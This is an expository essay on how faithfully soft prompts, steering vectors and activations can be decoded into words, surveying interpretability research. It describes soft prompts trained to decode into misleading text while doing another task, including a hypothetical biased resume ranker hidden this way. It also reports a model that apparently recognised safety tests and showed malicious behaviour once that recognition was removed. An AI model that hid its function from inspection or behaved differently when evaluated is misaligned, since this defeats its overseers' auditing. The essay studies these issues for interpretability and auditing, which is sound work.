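# How Trustworthy Is It to Decode Optimized Vectors into Words?

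## What it means to read a vector as words

Language models take in text and produce text, but in between they compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A typical vector has a few thousand entries, none of them labeled, so researchers often translate a vector into words to learn what it does. They look up the vocabulary items closest to it, pass it through the last part of the model and see which words come out, or ask another model to describe it. Any such procedure is a readout. How trustworthy a readout is depends on where the vector came from and what the reader takes the words to show.

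### From a sentence to a score for every word

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave one of Anthropic's Claude models the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model completed it with "8".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model often used in this literature, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven words thus become roughly eleven vectors. At this stage the vector for "is" contains nothing about spiders, legs or webs.

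The layers supply the rest (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as one running vector at each text position, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "spins" and "webs". Its feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. In symbols, leaving out some rescaling,

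$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h_0$ is the token embedding. Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers wrote. The value of an internal vector while the model processes a particular text is an activation.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one direction for every token. The inner product of the normalized vector with a token's direction is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At the last position of the example, "8" has the highest probability.

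In the middle layers, the residual stream holds intermediate results rather than a record of the current token or a prediction of the next one. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" there, a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. They used a readout called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Such results are to be expected because, as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* on the forum LessWrong points out, the residual stream is a bottleneck between layers, so whatever one layer works out for a later one has to be there in some form.

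A model therefore has two tables that relate tokens to vectors, one for input and one for output. In some models a single matrix serves as both, which is called weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models with a shared matrix, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those with two. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared shared matrices with the input and output matrices of similar untied models. The shared matrices were closer to the output matrices, because the training signal from the output dominates early on. So looking up the nearest token embeddings in a tied model means using a table that training shaped mainly for producing words.

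### Where the vector came from

Usually only one text produces a given activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different internal states at the last token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when the weights are randomly initialized, and ordinary training does not create any. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state.

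Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the proof to recover a prompt one token at a time. At the first position it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed state, then it fixes that token and moves to the next position. On the small model GPT-2, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. However, it needs the states at all positions of a layer. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

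A sentence embedding also has a source text. A separate embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, typically so that a search system can compare passages, and embedding inversion is the attempt to recover the passage from that vector. The guarantee just described concerns the internal states of models that generate text from left to right, so it does not automatically apply to sentence embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the existing inverters for other settings as trained and approximate.

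A soft prompt, by contrast, is a short sequence of vectors that a person places before the input, where word embeddings would go, and trains until the model does some task better. These are optimized vectors, and training need not keep them at the points that words occupy. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 such points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and training can end anywhere between them. Since the resulting vectors didn't come from text, there is no original text to recover, though one can look for text that would have the same effect, which may not exist.

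Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change what a model does, fall somewhere in between. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made them in a common way, by averaging the activations at the last token over 15 prompts that contain worked examples of a task and subtracting the average over 15 prompts that contain none. Each activation came from running the model on a text, but the difference between the averages did not.

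*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt puts the model in the state that steering produces. The set of prompts is countable, so prompts lead to only countably many states, and adding a steering vector to one of these states will practically never produce another. In experiments on three chat models of about a billion parameters or fewer, SIPIT recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

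They then forced a decoding by taking the nearest token at each position. One test prompt asked how to advise a person who wants to get ahead quickly at work. With a vector for an "evil" persona added, the model recommended wasting no time on mediocre people and not hesitating to sabotage. The nearest tokens to the steered activations spelled out the original question exactly, with no trace of the added vector, and the model answered that question with the usual advice about clear goals and strong skills.

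The theorem covers only exact matches, so a steered state very close to a prompt's state would still count as unreachable. The measured distances were large, but the models were small, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches as an open question. Whatever the answer, the kinds of vector differ in practice. Text decoded from an activation or a sentence embedding can be compared with the original text, but an optimized vector has no original, so its decoded words can only be checked against what the vector does.

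### Four claims that one readout can suggest

Suppose a readout returns "spider". A reader might take this to support any of the following:

1. The vector lies near this word.
2. The vector disposes the model to output this word.
3. The model uses this concept.
4. These words describe all that the vector does.

The claims are roughly in order of difficulty, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

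A vector can be close to a word without making the model likely to output that word. At the last position of the web-spinning sentence, the vector that enters the first layer is the token embedding of "is", plus any position information the model adds. Apart from that position information, its distance from "is" is zero, but the model does not output "is" next. It is easy to confuse the two in tied models, which use the same matrix to embed input words and to score output words. Scoring an embedding against this matrix includes taking its dot product with itself, so the input word tends to get the highest score even when the model has no tendency to repeat it.

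A model can be disposed to output a word without using the corresponding concept in its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model several tasks involving short passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all of them. They then swapped the "Spanish" and "French" components of the activations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model needs some information about the language to continue in it, but it was not using the representation that the readout had found. A claim that a model uses a concept should therefore specify the task it uses the concept for.

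The third claim holds in the spider example. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken middle step, the swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that such readouts often pick out something the model uses, but the swap failed often enough that each case still needs testing.

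**The model uses the concept, but the vector does other things too.** A list of words can be accurate and still omit most of what a vector contains. After the exchange the model still gave a number of legs, so its activations carried the question as well as the animal, and the word "spider" leaves the question out. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations by combining a small number of directions, each tied to one word, and this readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Even so, in their tests it had most of the effect on reasoning and on what the models could report, though the models could still parse their input and write fluently when it was suppressed.

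Even when the second claim fails, the vector may still affect the model's behaviour. Nadaf found steering vectors that produced the intended behaviour more than 90% of the time but decoded to incoherent tokens.

Careful authors claim only what they have tested. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to rank words against a direction in the residual stream, and presents the result as what the direction disposes the model to say, which is only the second claim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make a similar distinction for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from activations. A successful probe is evidence that the model encodes the property, but not that the model uses it. They regard simple vocabulary readouts as correlational in the same sense.

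### Faithful and plausible

The usual terms for this problem come from the study of explanations in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an interpretation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A readout of a single vector is faithful if it accurately describes what the vector does in the model, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, whether or not it is accurate.

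They argue that people therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on. Decoded tokens make it easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, because readers can usually find a theme in ten loosely related words and may have supplied most of it themselves.

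Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An interpretation simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. The degree of faithfulness is still difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers must rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

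How faithful decoded words need to be depends on their purpose. For debugging, they can be useful without being a true account of anything, as long as they correlate with whether the model's answers are correct. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) took readouts from the intermediate layers of six models, computed features such as how uncertain each layer's prediction was, and trained a classifier to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The classifier was about 75% accurate. For Llama 2 13B on trivia questions, it was 78% accurate, compared with 60% for asking the model how confident it was in its answer. For the newer Llama 3 8B, asking worked just as well as the classifier.

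Auditing a model for hidden aims requires the third claim. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in readouts from a model during safety tests, which suggests that the model had detected that it was being tested. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before, which is stronger evidence.

Privacy is a separate concern because the danger is that the readout succeeds. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores a model's internal states is in effect storing its users' text, and should have the same data-protection duties for both. The recovered words don't have to explain the model's behaviour to pose this risk, and anyone who has the original text can check them against it.

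The hardest case is making sure that a soft prompt received from someone else does nothing unwanted. This requires establishing something close to the fourth claim for a vector that had no original text.

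## Reading a soft prompt by its nearest tokens

The vectors of a soft prompt enter the model where token embeddings would go, so the simplest way to read them is to look up the tokens with the nearest embeddings. The lookup is quick and always returns words, even if the vectors are unrelated to them.

### Training and projection

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the basic training method, prompt tuning, with Google's T5 language models. They place $k$ vectors $P = (p_1, \dots, p_k)$ in front of the embedded input $E(x)$, run the model, and measure how much probability it gives to the correct output $y$. The error signal then travels back through the model to the vectors, and training adjusts only those. In symbols,

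$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta\big(y \mid [P; E(x)]\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which stay frozen. For the largest T5, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers, while the model has 11 billion weights. With their standard prompt of 100 vectors, Lester and colleagues matched the results of retraining all the weights at that size, on a collection of eight language tasks.

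Nothing in this loss rewards a vector for being close to a word. Nearest-token projection is a separate step after training, which replaces each vector $p_i$ with the token $t$ whose embedding $e_t$ is closest. "Closest" can mean several things. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, and training has produced the vector (1, 0.2):

| Measure | a = (1, 0) | b = (3, 1) | c = (0.5, 0.1) | Choice |
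|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (smaller is closer) | 0.20 | 2.15 | 0.51 | a |
| Dot product (larger is closer) | 1.00 | 3.20 | 0.52 | b |
| Cosine (larger is closer) | 0.981 | 0.992 | 1.000 | c |

Cosine compares only directions, and c points exactly the same way as the vector at half its length. The dot product also rewards long embeddings, which is why b wins. Euclidean distance depends on length in a less obvious way:

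$$\|p - e_t\|^2 = \|p\|^2 + \|e_t\|^2 - 2\, p \cdot e_t$$

The first term is the same for every token. If all token embeddings had the same length, the second would be as well, and the three measures would always agree. They disagree most when the vector doesn't point towards any token. For example, a vector of length 1 and a token embedding of length 1 at a cosine of 0.12 are 1.33 apart. A token embedding of length 0.1 at a right angle to the vector is only 1.005 away, so it ranks as nearer just because it is short. For a very long vector, the last term dominates the second, and the Euclidean ranking approaches that of the dot product.

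*Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters that turn speech into soft-prompt vectors for a frozen language model. The vectors were about as long as an average token embedding in Google's Gemma models, but nearly 13 times as long in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A Euclidean lookup would therefore tend to return tokens with short embeddings in Gemma and tokens with longer ones in Qwen. A list of decoded words means little without the distance or similarity measure used and the actual values.

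### What ordinary soft prompts decode to

Lester and colleagues, in the first results from this method, found that the five nearest neighbours of a trained vector by cosine similarity often formed a tight cluster, such as "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", or "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Words like "science" and "engineering" came up often in prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which are about nature or science. They suggested that the prompt might prime the model to read its input as scientific, but said this needed more investigation. The words made little sense when read in order.

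Finding five variants of "technology" near a vector is weaker evidence than it appears, because their embeddings are close to each other and a vector near one will be near the rest. Random vectors from the embedding space did not produce such clusters, so the clusters are not automatic. But by default, each vector started as the embedding of a class label (one of the answers the model had to give) or of a common word. A vector that had moved only a little would still have its starting word and related words as neighbours, and Lester and colleagues found that class labels typically persisted among the neighbours. The untrained prompt would have been a more informative comparison than random vectors. Starting points can't fully explain the result, though, since class labels also turned up near vectors that had started from random numbers.

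More recent reports are less encouraging. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, an article on a researcher's website, describes a prompt trained to make a model answer concisely. The tokens nearest to this prompt were "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word meaning "became", each with a cosine of around 0.09. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, say that such projections are often misleading. The vectors can instead be trained to stay readable, but Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, found with GPT-2 that this reduces performance.

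### Where the vectors lie

A cosine of 0.09 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar real tokens are to each other. For each of 10,000 tokens, Kielian and colleagues found the most similar other token in the vocabulary. The median cosine was between 0.55 and 0.63, depending on the model, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for the speech vectors.

The second range is close to what chance would give. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the nearest of 164,000 tokens if the token embeddings were spread evenly in all directions. Real embeddings aren't, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the token nearest to such a vector is mostly there by chance.

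In Gemma-2-2B, token embeddings and speech vectors are rarely close neighbours. Kielian and colleagues compared about 164,000 token embeddings with 12,000 speech vectors and listed the ten nearest neighbours of each. No token had a speech vector on its list, and only two speech vectors had a token on theirs. The directions along which tokens vary most also captured very little of the variation among speech vectors.

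Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues concluded in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing the two directly may be misleading. The model can still use vectors from those regions. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) confirms in experiments on small networks that prefixes made of vectors that match no token can be very effective.

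Soft prompts may also work differently from text inside the model. According to *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), written instructions and worked examples both changed how the model represented sentences around its twelfth layer. Soft prompts left the earlier layers largely unchanged and affected the last token in later layers. If that holds generally, there may be no written instruction that produces a soft prompt's effect in the same way.

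Two further experiments by Kielian and colleagues suggest that being close to tokens isn't enough to make a vector's nearest words reliable. In one, they carried speech vectors from one language model into another with a linear map fitted on tokens the two models share. One version of the map placed the vectors about as close to tokens as tokens are to each other, with cosines of 0.42 to 0.63, but the second model couldn't transcribe the speech from them. From Gemma-2 to Gemma-3, the word error rate was 273%, or about 2.7 errors for every word spoken. A map fitted on the speech vectors themselves kept them far from all tokens and lowered the error rate to 3.2%.

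The other experiment used real tokens. Kielian and colleagues replaced much of Gemma-3-4B's input vocabulary with embeddings from Qwen3-4B, again through a linear map. When the map was a pure rotation, the nearest neighbour of a mapped embedding was the correct token in 98% of held-out cases. But the model scored 54% on a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50% and the unmodified model gets 79%. With a more flexible map, the nearest neighbour was correct equally often, and the model scored 77%. So a vector can have the right nearest token and still not work as that token does in the model.

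These measurements may not apply to ordinary soft prompts. An adapter produces each speech vector from a short slice of audio, while an ordinary soft prompt is a fixed set of vectors for a whole task. If those vectors start as word embeddings and are trained only briefly, they may stay much closer to the vocabulary.

### A vision prompt that partly survives the swap

The main evidence in favour of nearest tokens comes from a prompt of that kind. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, adapts the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in specialized images, such as aerial photographs and pictures of industrial defects. The researchers had ten labelled images for each domain. They inserted one to three trainable vectors between the image and the query text, and started each vector at the embedding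 of a single space so that the query's meaning would initially be unchanged.

After training, they replaced each vector with its nearest token by cosine similarity and measured how much of the effect remained. They write in the main text that the swap "retains most of the adaptation". Their appendix reports how well the model's boxes match the real objects, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over nine datasets, the model scored 8.9 without the prompt, 13.1 with the trained vectors and 9.9 with the nearest tokens. The tokens therefore kept 1.0 of the 4.2 points gained, or about 24%. On the six datasets where the tokens beat the unprompted model, they kept about 33% of the gain. On two others, the tokens scored lower than no prompt, and on the last, every version scored zero.

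A third of the gain is still much more than gibberish should produce, but the figure is noisy. When the researchers retrained the prompts from different random seeds, scores varied by an average of 28% of their mean, and they advise treating differences of less than about one point as ties. Two of the six improvements are that small. Repeated evaluations of the same trained prompt gave nearly identical scores, so the larger improvements are probably real for these prompts, but another training run might produce a prompt whose nearest tokens don't help.

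The tokens' contribution is less clear. Each vector started training as a space, and the nearest text tokens stayed close to the initial ones. The swap may have inserted little more than blank space between the image and the query. The score of 8.9 is for a query with nothing inserted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokens' content from the effect of having any token there. Testing the same query with untrained spaces in those positions would separate the two.

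How much a decoding reveals also depends on what the prompt had to learn. In these tests the query still named the objects to look for, so the vectors only had to improve on a request the model could already follow. Even if a decoding lost everything the vectors had learned, the model would still score 8.9. The researchers also trained prompts with the object's name removed from the query, so that the vectors had to replace it. The nearest text tokens still stayed close to the starting point. But when the researchers searched the model's embeddings of image patches instead of words, the nearest neighbours were patches showing the object, which means the vectors held the missing information but a search restricted to words could not find it.

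An appendix on arithmetic gives a starker example. The researchers trained four soft prompts, each made of ten vectors, to make a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, add or multiply a list of numbers. The input contained no instruction, so the vectors had to convey the whole task, and with them the model answered correctly 86% to 100% of the time. Yet the nearest token to every one of the 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol, whether the task was addition or multiplication.

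The cosines were about 0.8, higher than those between typical real tokens in the speech experiments, so even a high cosine doesn't guarantee that the word is informative. The arithmetic prompts also differ from the vision prompts in model size and prompt length, so the contrast may not be due only to what they had to learn. Still, the comparison suggests a simple check. Anyone decoding a soft prompt can also decode a few prompts for unrelated tasks, and any words that come up for all of them are not about the task.

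### Several tokens for each vector

If a single token describes a vector badly, a mixture of tokens might do better. In *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to write each vector as a weighted sum of token embeddings, $p \approx r^\top E$, where the rows of $E$ are the embeddings and $r$ holds one weight per token. They used BERT, an older language model, and three-vector prompts for classifying reviews and news.

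An exact sum nearly always exists, which is a problem rather than an advantage. BERT has 30,522 tokens but only 768 dimensions, and any 768 linearly independent embeddings can be combined to give any vector whatsoever, including random noise. As Ju and colleagues acknowledge, there are infinitely many solutions. They therefore need some way of preferring one list of words to another, and they choose the weights that minimize

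$$\text{dist}(r^\top E,\, p) \;+\; \gamma \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \frac{1}{v} \sum_{t} r_t \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(p \oplus x) \,\|\, M(e_t \oplus x)\big) \right]$$

The first part keeps the mixture close to the vector. The second compares the model's output $M$ when the prompt contains the vector with its output when the prompt contains token $t$ instead. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, $v$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts. A token gets a large weight only if it affects the model's answers much as the vector does. Ju and colleagues also rule out negative weights and push most weights towards zero, to keep the list short.

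The search covers only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's own data. This speeds up the computation, but a prompt trained on film reviews can then decode only to words that are common in film reviews, so the result will tend to look relevant whatever the vector does.

Unlike most work on nearest tokens, Ju and colleagues' work includes a test with known answers. They decoded three prompts made of ordinary words as if they were soft prompts. For "What", the method put 41% of the total weight on the right word. "Exactly" got less than 1%, but its synonym "completely" got more than 20%, and "drama" came out mainly as "film". "Cat" got 1.3% in a jumble of other words. Ju and colleagues explain that "cat" doesn't help to classify film reviews, so the second part of the loss doesn't favor it. A Euclidean nearest-token lookup would have recovered all of these words, because each vector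 was exactly a token's embedding. The combination method is biased towards words that are useful for the task, even when the prompt contains something else.

On real soft prompts, it does far better than the nearest tokens. The table shows the percent accuracy of different replacements for soft prompts trained on 100 examples per class. The first three datasets are reviews with two classes, and AG News has four classes.

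| Prompt | SST-2 | IMDB | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | 78.4 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 86.5 |
| Nearest token | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Two nearest tokens | 50.2 | 60.9 | 50.1 | 55.5 |
| Weighted combination | 75.2 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| Random prompt | 49.9 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 39.7 |

On the review tasks, the single nearest token is no better than a random prompt. For the film reviews of SST-2, the nearest tokens by Euclidean distance were mostly words such as "the", "his" and "of", perhaps partly because their embeddings are short. Ju and colleagues recommend that later methods take the length of token vectors into account. For AG News, replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens lowered accuracy by 37 points, compared with 12 for the combination method, even though the nearest tokens look more like a sensible description of a news task. They included "National",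 "2005", "2004" and "government", while the combination method's included "Free", "than", "future" and "should".

The weighted combinations recover between 70% and 89% of the trained prompt's advantage over a random one, but the distances cast doubt on whether the words are faithful to the original vectors. The combinations were only 4% to 11% closer to those vectors, in squared distance, than the single nearest tokens were, which is unlikely to explain such a large gain in accuracy. The gain more probably comes from the second part of the loss, which selects tokens by their effect on the model's answers. If so, the combination is more a new prompt that imitates the vector on this task than a translation of it. It is also still a weighted sum of embeddings, which nobody could type in as text.

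To test whether the words themselves matter, Ju and colleagues kept only the five tokens with the largest weights for each vector and retrained the weights on the task. With 100 examples per class, accuracy was 70% to 79%, compared with 54% to 72% for the five nearest tokens and 57% to 72% for five random tokens. The selected tokens clearly work better, but the surprisingly high accuracy of the random tokens shows that retraining can produce much of the result by itself.

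They also used the decoding to predict a weakness. The decoded SST-2 prompt contained words such as "taste" and "quality", which suggested that the prompt made the model respond to judgements of anything, not just films. So they appended a sentence about food to each review, "The food tastes delicious" for negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" for positive ones. Accuracy fell from 78% to 52%. For a prompt trained on the full dataset, it fell from 87% to less than 3%.

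The weakness is real, and a decoding that helps someone find it is useful. But all three test sentences used words from the decoding and also expressed a strong opinion that contradicted the review. A similar sentence with none of the decoded words, such as one about the weather, would show whether the decoding had identified something specific or whether any contrary opinion has the same effect.

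## Soft prompts that do one task and read as another

A soft prompt that decodes to a clear but false description could fool a reader more easily than one that decodes to a jumble of rare tokens. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts that classify film reviews or news articles, but whose nearest tokens spell out an instruction for another task, a random sentence or a line of computer code.

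### Choosing the decoded text in advance

Their hypothesis concerns any model, any task and any target text $p_d$. Let $p^*$ be the best soft prompt for the task with as many vectors as the target has tokens. Let $\ell$ be the loss on test data, and let proj stand for nearest-token projection. Then there should be another soft prompt $\tilde{p}$ of the same length such that

$$|\ell(\tilde{p}) - \ell(p^*)| < \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{proj}(\tilde{p}) = p_d$$

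for some small $\Delta$. In other words, $\tilde{p}$ does the task almost as well as the best prompt but decodes to the chosen text, even if that text contradicts the task. Khashabi and colleagues let $\Delta$ depend on the model, the task and the length, and they set no limit on it. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute as stated, so the useful question is how much accuracy the disguise costs in practice.

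To find such prompts, they added a distance term to the usual training loss:

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma \, \frac{\|p - E(p_d)\|^2}{L}$$

Here $E(p_d)$ denotes the token embeddings of the target text, and $L$ is its length. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary prompt tuning. With a very large $\gamma$, the vectors would converge to the target's embeddings, and the prompt would have the same effect as the target text. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.01$. They initialized all their prompts, including the ordinary ones used for comparison, at the embeddings of the target text.

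The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large text collection. With five classification tasks and three random seeds, that makes 930 disguised prompts. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Word overlap is 100% when the decoded text has the same words as the target, ignoring articles and punctuation.

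| Task | Ordinary prompt | Disguised prompt | Word overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 classes) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 classes) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (subjective or objective, 2 classes) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (type of answer wanted, 6 classes) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Making the prompts read as something else never lowered accuracy by more than two points on average. One of the AG News prompts decoded word for word to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet it classified 89.2% of the articles correctly.

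Making a soft prompt read as an instruction for another task lowered accuracy by about 2.2% of its original value, averaged over the five tasks, while making it read as a random sentence lowered it by only 0.6%. An instruction may have an effect of its own that training has to overcome, though the two sets of texts also differ in other ways.

Khashabi and colleagues repeated the training with prompts kept close to correct descriptions of their task, using five descriptions for each task. If nearby words mattered to what a prompt does, these prompts should lose less accuracy than those kept close to irrelevant texts. They lost 1.6% on average, compared with about 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. The paper concludes that soft prompts do not relate to the task in this sense, which is a little too strong for five descriptions per task. Much of the average loss came from Subj, where it was 4.1%;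 the other four tasks averaged just under 1%. Prompts also lost less accuracy near true descriptions than near instructions for other tasks. The result rules out a large advantage for true descriptions, but not a small one.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* later reported a result consistent with this. Vision prompts that started at the word "detect" reached an average detection score of 9.6, while those that started at a blank space reached 12.4. The model scored 8.9 without a prompt. These were single training runs of a noisy method, but starting from a descriptive word didn't help much.

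Longer prompts are easier to disguise. On AG News, Khashabi and colleagues tried targets of 4 to 56 tokens. With 4 tokens, the overlap fell below 60%, partly because one wrong word weighs more in a short text and partly because a short prompt has fewer numbers to adjust. From 14 tokens on, the overlap was close to 100% with little loss of accuracy. The disguise also reduced accuracy less in larger models. On SST-2, the loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion).

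### Why many vectors decode to the same word

In GPT-2 Large, each vector of a soft prompt consists of 1,280 numbers. Looking up a single token for a vector discards nearly all the information in those numbers, because identifying one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens takes less than 16 bits.

The appendix to *Prompt Waywardness* proves that infinitely many vectors decode to each token. Take a token with embedding $e$, and let $r$ be the distance from $e$ to the closest other embedding. Now take any vector $v$ less than $r/2$ away from $e$. For every other embedding $e'$, the triangle inequality gives

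$$\|v - e'\| \;\geq\; \|e - e'\| - \|v - e\| \;>\; r - \frac{r}{2} \;=\; \frac{r}{2} \;>\; \|v - e\|$$

So $v$ is closer to $e$ than to any other embedding and decodes to the same token. The ball of vectors within $r/2$ of $e$ contains infinitely many points. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. A second proposition extends the result to all but a negligible share of the possible ways to assign vectors to tokens. It is less rigorous because it relies on drawing one of these assignments uniformly at random, and there is no standard way to do that.

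The experiments used the dot product to find the nearest token, and the dot product is not a distance in this sense, so some tokens may have no vectors that decode to them. For example, if a token's embedding lies exactly midway between two others, its dot product with any vector is the average of theirs and can never be larger than both. But if a token's dot product with some vector is strictly larger than every other token's, the same is true for all vectors close enough to that one, so infinitely many vectors still decode to that token.

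The propositions prove that many vectors decode to each token, but not that any of them perform a task. The experiments show that some do. Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the network. A soft prompt enters below the first layer, and every layer above it can amplify small differences between vectors that decode to the same word. This would account for the smaller drop in performance in larger models. However, the larger versions of GPT-2 have longer vectors as well as more layers, so comparing model sizes doesn't show which of the two matters.

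### From deliberate disguise to ordinary training

Training started these prompts at the target text and rewarded them for staying there. The experiment therefore shows that misleading prompts exist and are easy to make, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Even with the distance term, the decoded text sometimes contained words related to the task. Two of the SST-5 prompts decoded to their target texts with one word changed or added, and in both cases the new word was "terrible", a natural name for the lowest of the five ratings. One target sentence ended in "passive sheep" but decoded as "terrible sheep". These prompts scored 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than prompts that matched the same targets exactly. On AG News, where one of the four topics is sports, the unexpected words included "Category" and "Messi". Khashabi and colleagues present these as examples and don't count how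 often this happens, but an odd word in an otherwise fluent decoding seems worth following up. The absence of odd words means little, because a larger $\gamma$ can remove them while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

Nobody seems to have repeated this exact experiment on a model of current size. The closest evidence comes from *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, in which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts of 256 vectors for models of 4 to 35 billion weights, with no distance term. Each prompt was trained to make a model imitate a version of itself that had undergone further training in mathematics, coding or multi-step computer tasks. Each vector started as the embedding of a token. In the six models they examined, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting token after training.

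In five of the six models, training moved the vectors far from their starting tokens. The median cosine between a trained vector and its starting token was only 0.25 to 0.34, so the starting token's direction accounts for about 6% to 12% of the vector's squared length. Training seems to add a large component that points towards no particular token, so the starting token remains the nearest one.

So a soft prompt can read as a different task without anyone intending it. If someone initializes a soft prompt from a sentence and trains it in the usual way, its nearest tokens may well still spell out much of that sentence, whatever the prompt has learned. Anyone who reports a decoding should also report the starting tokens, because a decoding that mostly repeats them is not evidence about the task.

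Khashabi and colleagues worry most about deliberate use of such prompts. They imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking resumes. The prompt disadvantages a minority group, but its nearest tokens read as a harmless definition of the task, and the company shows customers that definition. Customers who try a few examples may also notice nothing if none involve that group.

This case is hypothetical, since each prompt in the experiments did one ordinary task and none combined an advertised task with a hidden one. But a prompt could be trained to produce a biased ranking just as it could be trained for any other task. The prompts that had to stay close to a true description show that a prompt can read correctly and still contain a lot of other content. There is no reason to expect the nearest tokens to expose the bias.

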